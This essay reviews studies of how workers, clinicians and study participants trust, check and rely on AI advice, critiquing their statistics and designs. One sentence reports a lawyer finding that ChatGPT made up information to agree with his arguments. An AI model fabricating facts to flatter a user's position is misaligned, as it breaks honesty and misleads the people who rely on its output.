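Workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. It was less common when they had more confidence in the AI (β = −0.69) and more common when they had more confidence in themselves (β = 0.26) or in their ability to evaluate the output (β = 0.31). Each coefficient is the change in log odds per point of confidence. For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, the model predicts 43% if she has one more point of confidence in the AI, or 66% if she instead has one more point of confidence in herself.

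Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neither association shows cause. Confidence in the AI might make people check less, but checking can also change their confidence. One lawyer in the survey had noticed that ChatGPT made up information to agree with his arguments, and people who find such errors will probably trust it less. The task could also explain both how confident people are and how much they check. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional was sure it could do that, and saw no need for critical thinking. The researchers accounted for the type of task but not its difficulty.

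The association with self-confidence could also arise because people who think highly of their own abilities are more inclined to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Nobody checked participants' work to see whether they had caught any errors. Participants also counted activities such as rewriting a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email as critical thinking, and a person can do both without noticing a false claim.

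The written answers are more informative about why people don't check the AI's output. Eighty-three participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 44 mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who risked losing his job if he missed his daily quota. Another 58 said the output was hard to inspect, for example because they didn't know the subject. More confidence would help those people only if they also learned more.

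### General trust and particular tasks

A person's overall trust in generative AI did not predict whether they reported critical thinking (β = −0.01), but their confidence in the AI for the particular task did. Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* that the effect of confidence depends on what the person is confident in. Surveys that measure only general trust in AI will miss this difference.

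In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, but 63.7% believed that AI would always need human oversight. Many of those who said they trusted the recommendations therefore presumably did not mean that they would follow them unchecked.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 clinicians. For stable patients on a ward, 75% said they trusted AI somewhat or strongly, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A single trust score would hide this difference. The clinicians may just be more cautious when a mistake could be fatal. The survey can't show whether their trust is well calibrated, because that depends on how accurate the AI is for each group of patients.

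### Dermatologists' experience, trust and reliance

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) compared what doctors said about trust with what they did. In the study, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and set it to be wrong on five of the images.

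With the advice, the doctors' accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, although accepting every recommendation would have scored 79%. Of the 1,384 cases where the doctor was first wrong and the AI right, the doctor ended up right in 139, a RAIR of 10%. Of the 569 cases where the doctor was first right and the AI wrong, the doctor stayed right in 487, an RSR of 86%. The doctors were therefore more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice (14%) than a wrong answer for right advice (10%).

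This doesn't prove that they were worse than chance at judging the advice. Küper and colleagues report that the doctors moved the slider slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. Some of these movements didn't affect the score, because an answer counted as right only if it was at least 61 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one. Suppose the lesion is malignant and a doctor always moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. If she starts at 63 and the AI wrongly rates it 20, she ends just below 59 and loses a right answer. If she starts at 50 and the AI correctly rates it 80, she ends at 53 and is still wrong. The rule also counted every answer near the middle as wrong, so the doctors may look less accurate than if they had simply chosen between benign and malignant.

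More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and relied on it less. They were less likely to switch to correct advice and more likely to resist wrong advice. But years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy on these images, either before or after the advice. Doctors with more than five years' experience gained 1.1 points from the AI and the others gained 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

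Trust predicted reliance only weakly. Küper and colleagues state that it explained up to 24.1% of the variation, but their test statistics imply about 6%. The larger figure appears to be the correlation coefficient, 0.241, before squaring.

More confident doctors were also more accurate, but some of this correlation comes from the scoring. The researchers inferred confidence from the slider and counted a first answer as confident if it was in the top or bottom fifth of the scale, so an answer near the middle counted as both unconfident and wrong.

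### People who overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overrate their performance reject too much advice. They focused on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their performance. Their 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right on four of the six questions in the first set. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the actual scores.

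| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The 101 people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer least often, and would have done much better by accepting all its advice. According to He and colleagues, overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance on AI. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI.

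The conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers sorted people by their score after the advice. Suppose two people would each get two of the six questions right alone, and each expects to finish with four. If one accepts all the advice and gets four right, that person counts as accurate, while the other, who ignores it and gets two right, counts as overestimating. Both may have overrated their own logic equally, but only the one who rejected the advice is classed as overconfident. The researchers could have avoided this by asking people to estimate their unaided score before they saw any advice.

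The size of the Dunning-Kruger effect is also hard to judge from these data. Among the 63 lowest scorers, 73% overestimated themselves, compared with 11% of the 63 highest scorers. But no one can overestimate a score of six out of six or underestimate a score of zero, so some of this pattern would appear even if everyone guessed their score at random.

About half the participants then took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated their scores improved their RAIR from 0.24 to 0.36, although this did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30.

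He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the second group too sure of themselves, or that seeing the AI make mistakes put them off its advice. Luck is another explanation. A person who happens to do well on six questions is more likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The reverse applies to people who had bad luck. Comparing each group with similar people who had no tutorial would show how much of the change was due to luck. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

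### Better scores and inflated estimates

AI can also make it harder for people to judge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored an average of three points higher than people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by an average of four (Renstrom, 2026), even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates (Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*). A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings.

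Someone who would have got 10 problems right alone might get 13 right with AI and believe she had got 17. She did improve, but by less than half as much as she thinks. We can't tell from her estimate whether she overrates herself or the AI, because both contributed to the score. If she credits herself, she may come to think that she is good at logic. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

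People who use AI sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test. On average, they underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant.

That study also measured whether people knew which of their answers were right. It calculated how often a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. The average was 75% for people without AI and 70% for those with the ordinary assistant, again not a significant difference. This ability matters more for handling advice than estimating one's total score well, because people need it to choose which answers to reconsider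 when an AI disagrees.

### When self-rated expertise measures confidence

Many studies of expertise and AI advice ask people how expert they are. The answers may reflect knowledge, confidence or both, and the two can affect reliance differently. In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. In the trial of an AI that sometimes withheld advice, the difference between experts and others appeared only when skill was self-rated.

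This can mislead. Suppose, for example, that confidence raises the rate at which people reject advice by 20 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong, while knowledge raises it by 30 points for wrong advice only.

| | Reject wrong advice | Reject right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge, unsure | 20% | 10% |
| Little knowledge, confident | 40% | 30% |
| Much knowledge, unsure | 50% | 10% |
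| Much knowledge, confident | 70% | 30% |

If the four groups are equally large, confidence is unrelated to knowledge. A researcher who asks people to rate their expertise will in effect compare the confident with the unsure. The confident reject 55% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice, and the unsure reject 35% and 10%. Self-rated experts would therefore seem better at resisting errors in an experiment with only wrong advice, and stubborn in one with only right advice. Both results would come entirely from confidence. If the researcher tested knowledge instead, people with more knowledge would reject 60% of wrong advice and people with less would reject 30%, while both would reject 20% of right advice.

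People who know more are often more confident, so self-ratings usually contain some information about knowledge, though nobody can tell how much without a test. Lee and colleagues suggest that building workers' expertise, and the confidence that goes with it, might improve critical thinking. But they measured confidence and not expertise, and raising confidence alone could make people reject more good advice.

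Researchers can separate actual expertise from self-rated expertise by testing people on similar cases without AI before the experiment and also asking them to rate themselves. Job titles and years of experience are harder to inflate than self-ratings, but they can't replace a test. Among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, years of experience predicted who would resist the AI's advice but not who would diagnose the lesions correctly.
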